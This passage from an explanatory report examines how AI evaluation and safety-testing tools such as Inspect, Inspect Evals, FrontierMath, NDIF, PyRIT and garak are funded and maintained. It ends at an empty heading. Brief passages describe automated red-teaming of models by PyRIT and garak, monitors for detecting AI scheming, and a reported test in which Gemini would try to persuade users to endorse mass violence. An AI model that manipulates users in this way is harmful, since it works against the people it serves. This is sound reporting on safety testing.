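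Even with such a large backer, Epoch AI could not fund everything it wanted. It approached several potential funders before OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. To turn down a company's money, an organisation needs more than one philanthropic donor able to pay for a project of that size.

### Pooled funds and groups of funders

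A pooled fund can provide a large sum without relying on one donor. The Audacious Project, run from the nonprofit TED, brings together donors such as the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott to support a new group of projects each year. In 2024 it raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project by METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*.

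The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) set a goal of making it possible by 2027 to test any new AI system rigorously before release. If METR's share covers the three years from 2025 to 2027, it comes to about $5.7 million a year. METR planned to use the money to develop tests and to help companies and governments run them. Some of the money may also support shared software, since METR contributes code to Inspect, but neither METR nor the Audacious Project gives a figure for maintenance. The fund selects new projects each year, so METR cannot count on a second award.

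FAR.AI assembled several funders itself. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its main supporters in 2025 as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the industry-backed AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI argued that this diversity would protect its independence and help it cope with changes in funding. That may well be true, but FAR.AI didn't publish how much each funder gave, and an organization with many funders can still depend on one. Epoch, for example, names nine donors but gets nearly all its money from one of them. FAR.AI planned to spend its funding on doubling its research staff to more than 30, starting a governance team and running fellowships and events.

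Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, made smaller grants for more immediate needs. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling about $1.16 million. Two of them, $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, another nonprofit, were for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. Both groups were working for the European Union's AI Office, which was due to gain enforcement powers in August 2026.

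Founders Pledge chose to fund FAR.AI partly because of an earlier test, in which Google's Gemini refused a direct request for material endorsing mass violence but would try to persuade a user to endorse it. After FAR.AI disclosed the result, Google built its own tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on such topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from Founders Pledge, which funds FAR.AI.

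A third grant, of $63,000, went to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI. Testers often don't record the settings that affect a model's score, which makes results hard to compare. The coalition created a standard format for recording results, which the US government's CAISI has adopted. The grant pays for Eval Cards, a public dashboard for comparing results in that format.

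The remaining $401,600 went to policy work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and communications to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations.

Venture investors also make grants. In June 2025 the investment firm a16z announced awards to the teams behind SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, and ARC Prize, which runs reasoning benchmarks. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) describes the awards as "grant funding (not an investment)", so the firm took no equity, but does not give the amounts. As an investor in technology companies, a16z may still gain from better public tests of AI models and from goodwill among the people who build them.

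### Do funders neglect upkeep?

Open Philanthropy has favoured new tests in its calls for evaluation work. The benchmark call that opened in 2023 awarded $25 million before closing in July 2024. Open Philanthropy required each project to create a set of tasks for AI agents and publish results from at least one agent, so repairing an existing benchmark would not have qualified. It expected grants of $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years.

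Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for capability evaluations offered between $200,000 and $5 million per grant for harder tests, better evaluation science, and improvements to outside access and infrastructure. Maintaining a shared framework might have qualified as infrastructure, but the announcement did not mention maintenance. The call for technical safety research did not include software maintenance among its 21 research areas either, although existing nonprofits could apply for general support. In 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find founders for new institutions that would take on safety problems "that no one owns". Maintaining shared tools arguably fits that description, but the project again emphasizes starting something new.

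Even grants with "improvements" in their titles have paid for new measurements rather than repairs. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) funded a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians do on the problems, and further testing of models. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) funded a similar comparison with human experts on a virology test. Both add useful information about existing benchmarks, as does a dashboard funded through Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025). A 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, which is much closer to maintenance, appears among Epoch AI's collaborations with OpenAI.

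| Funding | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's benchmark call, 2023–24 | $25,000,000 | New benchmarks for AI agents |
| Founders Pledge to FAR.AI and Apart Research, 2026 | $700,000 | New tests of manipulation |
| Good Ventures to Epoch AI, 2025 | $70,000 | Human comparison and further testing |
| Founders Pledge to the EvalEval Coalition, 2026 | $63,000 | Dashboard of results |
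| Good Ventures to SecureBio, 2025 | $37,000 | Human comparison |
| Good Ventures to SecureBio, 2025 | $18,550 | Dashboard of results |

New tests received $25.7 million of this money, about 136 times the $188,550 for work on existing tests and their results. None of that $188,550 was specifically for repairs. The ratio is rough because it compares a whole call with a few individual grants and leaves out general support.

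The public record suggests that funders seldom make grants specifically for maintaining evaluation software. The main reason to doubt that they neglect maintenance altogether is that recipients can spend general support on it. General support made up over $44 million of Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch. EleutherAI receives philanthropic money and employs a maintainer, and the a16z grants also went to teams with established benchmarks. But recipients rarely publish what they spend on maintenance, and a funder that requires no written accounts may not know either.

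Foundations can fund maintenance when they choose. In another listing on Granted AI, Coefficient Giving offers to help scholars "build and maintain" continuously updated literature reviews.

Funders have a reasonable argument for putting most of their money into new tests, since repairing a benchmark adds little once every leading model gets nearly full marks. Open Philanthropy justified its 2025 call partly by noting that models were quickly reaching the top of existing benchmarks. The argument is much weaker for frameworks such as Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness, because new tests run on them too and create more maintenance work.

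Just five per cent of the $25 million benchmark call, or $1.25 million, would have covered Arcadia Impact's full plan for Inspect Evals for about two and a half years. The plan costs £360,000 a year, converted here at $1.33 to the pound.

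## Government staff, contracts and public research money

Governments pay for shared AI testing and research tools in three ways. They can have their own staff write the software, as Britain did with Inspect. They can pay for work through contracts, as with Inspect Evals, though that contract covered only part of what the project needed, so Arcadia Impact had to ask donors for money in 2025. They can also pay a university to build a facility for many researchers, as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has done for the study of large models' inner workings.

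### A tool written by civil servants

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so public money pays its engineers. One of them, J.J. Allaire, led the development of Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute (Husain, 2025, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*). He had earlier founded RStudio, a company that makes programming tools for data analysis. Another government could copy this arrangement, but it could hardly count on finding such an experienced toolmaker who was available.

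The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) released Inspect under the MIT licence on 10 May 2024. Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, had personally cleared the release, according to the institute's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said Inspect was inspired by open releases including EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and Pythia, and called it "our effort to contribute back". The institute didn't say how much staff time Inspect took, so it is hard to compare the cost of writing a tool in-house with the cost of contracting it out.

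Outsiders soon began contributing code to Inspect. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that it had more than 50 contributors by late 2024. *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), later put the number above 240. AISI now shares core development with Meridian Labs, where Allaire is a founder.

The two organisations also write many of Inspect's add-ons. A February 2026 list from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) credits six of 20 to AISI and seven to Meridian Labs. AISI's six include three sandboxes, a package for building hacking tests and a framework for experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. Its staff seem to have concentrated on tools the institute needs for its own testing of dangerous abilities. Meridian Labs' seven include two tools for analysing results and one for managing large numbers of runs.

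The Engineering Playbook explains how AISI built the systems that a team testing advanced models needs besides a framework. These are somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to track and limit spending on model providers, and computers large enough to host open models. AISI found that most teams build all this from scratch. The playbook links to AISI's code where a public version exists. Volunteers seldom write this kind of documentation, and it would be hard to write without having run such systems.

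Government support can disappear when ministers or priorities change. Inspect has survived two such changes so far. The Conservative government that released it lost power two months later, and in February 2025 the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

### Why a government may prefer an open tool

In *Case study*, Allaire (2024) argued that open code would help people trust the government's tests, because independent researchers could examine the methods. He also expected outside contributors to improve the software, and wide use to give AISI influence over how others test AI. Allaire was describing his own project, but some of these benefits have appeared. An AISI engineer quoted by Arcadia Impact said that bug reports and feature requests from users of Inspect Evals had been very useful in guiding Inspect's development.

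A common tool also makes results easier to compare. If AISI and a company use the same software but get different scores for the same model, they can look for the cause more easily. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), published on a European Commission website, presented Inspect as a response to the difficulty of standardising AI tests.

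An open licence also gives the government more choice of suppliers. If it is unhappy with a contractor, it can hire another to work on the same code without buying the rights. The government can still keep sensitive material private, because an Inspect test stores its tasks separately from the framework. AISI can therefore publish the software without publishing tasks on subjects such as biological weapons.

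Husain lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the developers that have adopted Inspect, and the licence doesn't require them to pay or contribute anything. This could be seen as a taxpayer subsidy to rich companies, but AISI needed the software anyway and benefits when companies test their models in the same way. The objection is stronger for maintenance, because each additional user can bring more bug reports and requests, a problem Inspect Evals ran into within a year.

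### How the Inspect Evals contract fell short

AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation, launched Inspect Evals, a shared collection of benchmarks, in November 2024. Many organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, and the collection was meant to reduce this duplication. In January 2025 AISI began paying Arcadia Impact to manage the collection.

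By September, Arcadia Impact had delivered work worth roughly £110,000. It could not give an exact figure because its first contract also covered a related project. Even before the shortfall, the nonprofit was subsidising the government project by spending some of its own money on contractors, including analysts who built a model to estimate the project's costs.

The work of reviewing contributions grew as use of the collection grew. Arcadia Impact asked AISI to fund an increase in its capacity from 1.5 to 3.0 full-time equivalent staff. Instead, AISI offered £53,000 for September to November, which reduced capacity to 1.2. Arcadia Impact attributed the reduction to AISI's tight budget and a new requirement to take 20% value added tax out of the contract's total.

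VAT may explain the whole reduction. If AISI's total payment had stayed the same and Arcadia Impact had lost 20% of it to VAT, capacity would have fallen from 1.5 to 1.2 FTE (1.5 × 0.8). The tight budget would then explain why AISI did not agree to 3.0 FTE. VAT goes to the Treasury, so one part of government was taking back money that another part had set aside for maintenance. In Britain, a payment for services usually carries VAT but a grant that buys nothing for the donor usually doesn't, so a grant of the same size might have paid for more work.

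Arcadia Impact calculated from past demand that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, presumably per week, to meet its response targets reliably, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The targets were three days for a first reply to a pull request, 24 hours for later replies, and three days for a response to a bug report, usually with a fix. The 68 hours did not account for growth in demand or urgent requests.

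Without more money, Arcadia Impact expected either to lose most of its management or to almost stop reviewing pull requests and fixing bugs. It asked donors on Manifund for a $50,000 bridge grant to keep the work going while it looked for longer-term funders.

Regrantors supplied the full amount. Marius Hobbhahn, who had also funded Duong, gave $10,000, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Nanda acknowledged that evaluations were not his field and cited users' endorsements. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested funding of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

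The grant of about £37,000 brought the planned three-month budget to £90,000. Donors were therefore covering about 41% of the cost of a collection that both the British and US governments used.

### Why the staffing figures do not scale

On Arcadia Impact's figures, the grant increased the budget by 70% but raised capacity by 150%:

| | Contract alone | Contract and bridge grant |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for three months | £53,000 | £90,000 |
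| Stated capacity | 1.2 FTE | about 3.0 FTE |
| Budget per FTE for three months | about £44,200 | £30,000 |

The extra £37,000 appears to pay for 1.8 full-time-equivalent staff at about £20,600 each, less than half the contract rate. Arcadia Impact did not explain the difference, though it said its public request omitted some details of the budget changes.

VAT cannot explain the gap in budget per FTE. Arcadia Impact seems to have treated the £53,000 as money it could spend, which suggests that the figure excluded VAT. Even if it included VAT, the budget per FTE would be about £36,800 under the contract and £27,100 with the grant, which is still a large gap.

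The figures of 1.2 and 3.0 FTE probably count different people. At 37.5 hours a week, 1.2 FTE is 45 hours, the upper limit Arcadia Impact gave for its engineers alone. But it described the 3.0 FTE as covering all its staff costs. The six people named in the request, including an engineering manager and a technical lead, planned to work a total of 109 to 133 hours a week, or 2.9 to 3.5 FTE. The £53,000 therefore probably had to pay for some management as well as the 1.2 FTE of engineering.

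The technical lead, Jay Bailey, was also not due to start until mid-October, halfway through the period. Counting him at half his weekly hours lowers the team's average to between 2.4 and 3.0 FTE. Three months with the whole team in place would have cost more than £90,000, so the annual cost of £360,000 calculated from Arcadia Impact's figures may be too low.

### Funding since November 2025

It is unclear who has paid for Inspect Evals since the bridge grant. Jay Bailey wrote in an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that AISI was contracting Arcadia Impact to maintain the collection. He must have written this after taking the job, so the contract was probably still running, or had been renewed, after mid-October 2025. He also mentioned a restructure that made future hiring uncertain.

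New versions of the project have continued to come out, and AISI credited the collection to itself in its February 2026 list of add-ons, but the money could come from somewhere else. The maintainers gave reasons other than a tighter budget for the May 2026 decision to stop accepting new evaluation code, although a tighter budget would also be a plausible reason.

### What contracts do to a maintainer's priorities

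Important users of Inspect Evals sometimes needed help within about 24 hours. If one such request takes eight hours in a week when the team has 45 hours available, 37 hours remain for ordinary work, or 54% of the 68 the team needed. A volunteer's pull request is then likely to wait, even if it would help more people. Arcadia Impact tried to keep some time free for emergencies but couldn't when it was short of engineers.

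A client can also affect which improvements seem most important. When Arcadia Impact asked users for feedback in September 2025, the detailed replies came from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. Government testers wanted to run evaluations across hundreds of computers at once, which matters less to a student with a small budget. They also wanted fewer errors and easier ways to modify a test, which would help almost everyone. Arcadia Impact had also interviewed more than a dozen researchers and engineers in June, including some at universities, so it did not rely on government staff alone.

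The other problem was the short contract. When Bailey joined, the project's funding was secure for only another six or seven weeks. Most of his colleagues worked part-time alongside other commitments, including a job at a bank, a university degree and contract work for Anthropic. This is a sensible way to staff a project with uncertain income, but it makes it easier for people to leave. It also means that someone paid to maintain a government's tests may be working for a company whose models those tests measure.

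Managers also have to spend time preparing the next contract. If writing a proposal, agreeing terms and planning staffing takes 30 hours per contract, four contracts a year take 120 hours, compared with 30 for a single annual contract. Arcadia Impact hoped the bridge grant would give it time to work out a longer-term approach to fundraising.

Public procurement rules add work but make it harder for officials to hand contracts to friends. Contracts Finder (2026), a government website, lists a six-month AISI contract for research on AI in critical national infrastructure. AISI used a dynamic purchasing system, in which suppliers qualify for a list and then compete for individual jobs or sometimes receive them directly. Bidding closed on 5 December 2025 and work began a month later. The notice marked the contract as suitable for small firms and charities, but a small nonprofit still has to qualify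 and prepare a bid before it earns anything.

AISI has spent far larger sums on other evaluation work. In July 2025 the department announced that it had awarded a contract, in Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Stotles, a procurement database, values the contract at £5 million and names the supplier as Rethink Priorities UK. Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration* describes a contract with Smarter Society to run a fund for obtaining evaluations from outside organisations.

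| Work | Value |
|---|---|
| Research and evaluations on hacking and autonomous abilities | £5,000,000 |
| Administration of a fund for outside evaluations | £2,300,000 |
| Six months of research on AI in critical infrastructure | £348,959 |
| Three months of maintenance for Inspect Evals | £53,000 |

The largest contract would pay for nearly 14 years of Arcadia Impact's full plan at £360,000 a year. This comparison is rough because the larger contracts may run for several years and cover work that is harder or more secret. An evaluation of whether a model can help attack a power station, for example, may never be published. Still, AISI could probably have afforded to maintain Inspect Evals and appears to have chosen to spend most of its money elsewhere.

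The US government's CAISI also used the collection, but the only government contract that Arcadia Impact described was with AISI. Governments, like other users, have an incentive to let someone else pay. They could instead share the cost under a longer contract with a fixed number of hours for ordinary maintenance.

### Technical assistance for the EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office also pays outside experts for help. METR gets a small part of its income from a technical-assistance contract to advise the office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR does not mention any public software that has come out of the contract.

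Such a contract could still help open tools indirectly. It gives METR another reason to employ people who understand evaluations, and METR contributes code to Inspect. METR also lists AISI as a supporter, so it receives public money from both Britain and the EU. But METR can spend that money on research, advice or staff without improving a shared tool. If the AI Office wanted public software from its contracts, it would need to ask for the code under an open licence and pay someone to maintain it. Philanthropic funders have paid for some of the tests made with the AI Office in mind, including those by FAR.AI and Apart Research.

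### A shared facility paid for by a research agency

The NSF is funding the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a national-scale computing facility that lets US researchers examine a large language model while it runs. A team at Northeastern University develops NDIF, and the university announced the $9 million grant in May 2024 (Northeastern University, 2024).

Interpretability researchers need this kind of help because large models are expensive to run. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 800 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, so it has to run on several expensive chips. Companies rent out models of this size cheaply, but users normally see only the answers, not the calculations behind them. The NSF said in its announcement that academic researchers had no platform that revealed those calculations in leading models. If many universities share one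 facility, they don't each have to buy enough chips for a large model and leave them idle between experiments.

The NSF is committing NDIF's $9 million in stages. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, an entry in a database of US government awards, shows an initial commitment of $1,609,400. By October 2025 the NSF had committed $6,191,643, or 69% of the announced total, leaving about $2.8 million uncommitted. The award is a cooperative agreement, which means the agency stays more involved in the work than it would with an ordinary grant.

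This arrangement gives a university team more time and money than Arcadia Impact had. At $1.33 to the pound, the $6.2 million already committed by October 2025 would cover Arcadia Impact's full annual plan for about 13 years. But NDIF has to run a service as well as maintain software, and its users need access to its computers. A user of Inspect can keep a copy of the code if AISI withdraws, but a copy of NDIF's software would be of little use to a researcher without the chips to run a large model.

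NDIF says its computing capacity comes from Delta, a system at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that the NSF also funds. The project therefore doesn't have to buy its own supercomputer, but it depends on the NSF for both its funding and its computing. If the NSF renewed the Northeastern team's funding but stopped supporting Delta, the team would have to find another computer before researchers could continue their experiments.

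## Money, computing credits and code from AI developers

Researchers using a public supercomputer like Delta can study only models whose weights are available. Testing a company's unreleased model requires the company's cooperation, so AI developers can offer evaluators access as well as money. They commission benchmarks, let testers use their models for free, pay into a shared fund, and publish tools their staff have written.

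### What OpenAI bought from Epoch AI

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a developer paying for a benchmark. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Nat Friedman, who also backed EleutherAI, had paid for a pilot. OpenAI then commissioned 300 advanced problems and contributed technical expertise.

Under the agreement, OpenAI owns all 300 problems, an arrangement Epoch AI describes as typical of commissioned work. Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI as a holdout set, used to check whether a score is genuine. OpenAI has the solutions to the other 250. Epoch can test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

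| | OpenAI | Epoch AI | Other AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the problems | Yes | No | No |
| Has 250 problems with solutions | Yes | Yes | Only with OpenAI's permission |
| Has the 50 holdout problems | Problems without solutions | Yes, with solutions | Only with OpenAI's permission |
| Can test a model on the benchmark | Yes, on its own computers | Yes | Through Epoch |

Epoch has not said what OpenAI paid. A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. The advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 per problem and a salary of $200,000 a year for a project lead, for about seven months' work. At those rates, 300 problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000 and the project lead about $117,000. Other staff and overheads would add to this, but the lower half of the commenter's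 range seems more likely.

### When contributors and the public found out

Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch disclosed the connection in a footnote to a revision of its paper. The footnote thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers.

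Many of the mathematicians still didn't know that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them in shared online editors. In January 2025 a contractor using the name Meemi published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong. Meemi believed most contributors had expected that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would run the tests, and argued that they should have been able to decide whether to help knowing the actual terms. The press soon reported the complaint in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

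Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing where the money came from or that OpenAI had access to the data. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so systematically and had not named the company.

Epoch AI later gave a slightly different account, saying the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company had sponsored the work. The two accounts are compatible if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but allowed it to mention an unnamed company. In that case, Epoch could have warned every contributor before they started, and the contract only partly explains its failure to do so.

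### Why access to the answers matters

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Commenters urged Epoch to get this in writing. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders could hardly check it and companies sometimes train on test data without noticing.

A developer can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it. For example, a company could build 20 small models, each with a slightly different training method, run them all on the 250 problems and use the best-scoring method to improve its next product. A rival that has to ask Epoch for each score can't do this nearly as often. Some commenters objected strongly because they thought contributors had meant to help warn the public about dangerous progress and might now have sped it up.

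Others were less worried. One commenter asked why OpenAI would need these problems when it already had so many others to train on. Another thought informing the world about AI's abilities was probably worth more than any help the benchmark gave OpenAI.

Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without testing the model on the holdout set, which was still in development. Besiroglu's reply had given the impression that the set already existed.

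Even a finished holdout set of 50 problems allows only a rough check. If a model solves 25% of them, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 13% to 37%. If the model's real success rate were 2% rather than 25%, it would usually solve about one problem instead of 12 or 13, so the test would reveal severe cheating. It would probably miss a score inflated from 20% to 25%. OpenAI also receives the text of the 50 problems and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

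### How Epoch chooses its clients now

OpenAI later commissioned a harder set of problems. For this and later projects, Epoch promised that all contributors could find out about industry funding and data access before taking part, and that it would disclose both publicly without being asked.

Epoch AI now lists 17 collaborations and consultations with 13 organisations. Eight of the 17 are with developers of leading models: three each with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one each with xAI and Anthropic. The other clients and partners include the EU AI Office, the UK's science department, investment firms and METR, which worked with Epoch on a software engineering benchmark. Epoch gives no amounts and may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

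OpenAI's two newer projects are the audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for Epoch's collection of unsolved problems. Google DeepMind's newest is an evaluation of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, so Epoch has tested the system on problems that a competitor owns.

Before accepting work, Epoch asks itself six questions:

- Will the partner be making important decisions that affect the course of AI?
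- Will the project deepen Epoch's understanding of AI?
- Will Epoch release the work publicly?
- Will Epoch have full editorial independence over what it publishes?
- Can Epoch learn from the partner?
- Is the price at least as high as an industry consultant would charge, so that Epoch doesn't subsidise its clients?

FrontierMath would probably have passed all six, because OpenAI makes important decisions about AI, and Epoch learned a great deal about what models can do and was free to publish their scores. None of the questions covers who will own a benchmark or which companies will see the answers. Epoch addresses those matters through a separate commitment to disclose its sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Disclosure lets mathematicians refuse to contribute and readers treat the sponsor's score with caution, but the sponsor can still have an advantage over its competitors.

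### METR's free tokens

METR has a stricter policy on money. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and takes no payment for assessing the risks of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR's *Why donate?* says the organization also cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It was previously open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half its funding.

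METR's conflict-of-interest policy applies to its assessments of companies. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and to disclosing in the assessment report any that remain.

METR does accept free tokens, however. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies normally charge by the token. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR tokens and access to models, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR calls the amount significant and has acknowledged that free access creates a conflicting incentive.

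How much this matters depends on whether METR could afford to buy the tokens itself. To use invented figures, an evaluation with 200 tasks, eight attempts at each task and $25 of tokens per attempt would cost $40,000, and ten such evaluations a year would cost $400,000. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Buying the tokens would take 8% of one such budget, which would be painful but possible. Long tasks and heavy everyday use of coding assistants could raise the bill considerably.

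METR cannot buy access to unreleased models in the same way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report and see the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's description of the arrangement. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence was disclosed. A company could therefore keep some evidence from readers, even if METR reached its conclusions freely.

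Organizations that receive access must also keep some information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only certain staff can see. The system covers non-public access and METR's relationships with AI companies. METR probably could not get sensitive information without such rules, but they also make it harder for outsiders to judge how METR treats each company.

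METR responds to concerns about its independence mainly by saying that its money comes from a wide range of independent donors. This addresses the concern about tokens well, because donors could pay for them if a company stopped providing them, but it is less convincing about access. If a company withdrew access to its unreleased models after a critical report, donations could not restore it. METR could still test other companies' models, but the company that withdrew access would escape scrutiny.

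One remedy would be for companies to commit in advance to giving evaluators access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR called for outside evaluators to have formal arrangements and access commitments. METR said it did not have these at the time, although companies had given it non-public access and computing credits. A company that had promised three years of access, for example, would find it harder to punish METR for an unwelcome finding by withdrawing access.

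### The AI Safety Fund

A pooled fund can make the link between a developer and the people its money supports less direct. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The other contributors were Jaan Tallinn, who has also given to Epoch, and three philanthropic organisations: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The contributors together provided more than $10 million.

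At first, the Meridian Institute administered the fund independently through Meridian Prime. Neither is connected with Inspect's co-developer, Meridian Labs. The fund made its first research grants in April 2024, and its next calls for proposals closed in January 2025. That June the Meridian Institute announced it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund's management. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* confirms that the Forum still runs the fund directly.

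In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum named 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The average grant was at least about $455,000, and at most about one in nine proposals succeeded. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions "a rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers. The call closed before the administrator changed, so it is also unclear how much of the selection Meridian had completed.

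Many of the grants were for testing AI models. SecureBio received money to evaluate whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to evaluate hacking by agents that operate computers. Faculty AI, a British company, was funded to automate red-teaming for biological risks, and Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming, or covert pursuit of the wrong goals, from an agent's visible behaviour alone. Other recipients were studying how groups of AI agents interact or how to detect dangerous proteins. Maintenance of existing tools does not appear in any of the 11 project titles, and the Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined research projects.

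The change of administrator weakened the fund's main protection against influence. When an outside institute ran the fund, a grantee who published an embarrassing result about OpenAI's model could expect someone other than OpenAI's industry body to handle the next application. Now the Forum manages the money. Its founding members compete with one another, which may stop any one of them from steering grants towards its own interests, but they all have an interest in avoiding research that makes the whole industry look careless. Publishing the reviewers' names and their reasons for each grant would help outsiders judge whether that shared interest affects which projects get funded.

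### Tools written by company staff

Some developers support open-source testing by publishing tools their employees already need. Microsoft's PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, began in 2022 as scripts that the company's red team wrote to attack generative AI systems. Microsoft released it in February 2024, crediting Gary Lopez with creating the project and four colleagues with the engineering (Microsoft, 2024).

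PyRIT sends a prompt to the system being tested, scores the response and uses the score to decide what to send next. It can repeat this until it reaches the attacker's goal. In one exercise on a Copilot product, Microsoft's red team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks. Staff still choose the strategy and investigate the weak points that PyRIT finds.

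Microsoft still maintains PyRIT. It moved the code to its main GitHub account, according to a notice reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, and has since added a graphical interface. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes connections to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as Microsoft's own cloud. The company has a commercial reason to keep the tool working, because its AI Red Teaming Agent, a service in Azure AI Foundry, uses PyRIT's attack strategies (Microsoft, 2025).

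NVIDIA's garak started outside the company in 2023, when Leon Derczynski, a professor at the IT University of Copenhagen, developed it during a sabbatical at the University of Washington. The tool scans a language model for weaknesses much as a security scanner checks a computer network. Its "probes" send attacks to the model, and its "detectors" check whether the answers show a failure. Because answers vary, the 2024 version sent each prompt ten times by default.

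garak came to NVIDIA along with its creator. In August 2024 Derczynski and Erick Galinkin demonstrated it at the DEF CON hacking conference as NVIDIA researchers, but DEF CON's *Garak* still gave Derczynski's personal GitHub account as the project's address. The code moved to NVIDIA's account that November. A copy of NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* from the following month told existing users how to switch to the new address and still carried a copyright notice in Derczynski's name. The move therefore looks more like an employer adopting a researcher's project than a company buying one.

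Derczynski now leads garak with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails team, according to NVIDIA's *Leon Derczynski*. NVIDIA and outside contributors update the tool, and version 0.17.0 came out in September 2026. NVIDIA promises in *garak* to continue backing the tool. Derczynski first released the code under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. garak now uses the Apache licence, which, like Inspect's MIT licence, allows closed commercial products. Open Core Ventures' *HTTPS for AI* describes one commercial security platform built on garak.

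A salary from Microsoft or NVIDIA gives a maintainer much more security than the month-to-month grants Duong received, but it lasts only as long as the employer wants the work done. In 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a red-teaming tool for older kinds of machine learning. When it found that Counterfit did not meet its needs for generative AI, it built PyRIT instead. That was a sensible technical decision, but a company can make such a decision without consulting the outsiders who rely on its tool.

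The conflict of interest is smaller with an attack tool than with a benchmark, because anyone can read PyRIT's or garak's code, add attacks and replace a scoring method they distrust. A user who runs only the default tests still relies on the judgement of the company that made the tool about which attacks matter, and companies have little incentive to highlight the attacks that work best on their own products. Developers have dealt with this differently. Anthropic passed Petri to Meridian Labs, while OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes a testing tool.

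### Should developers pay for tests of their own models?

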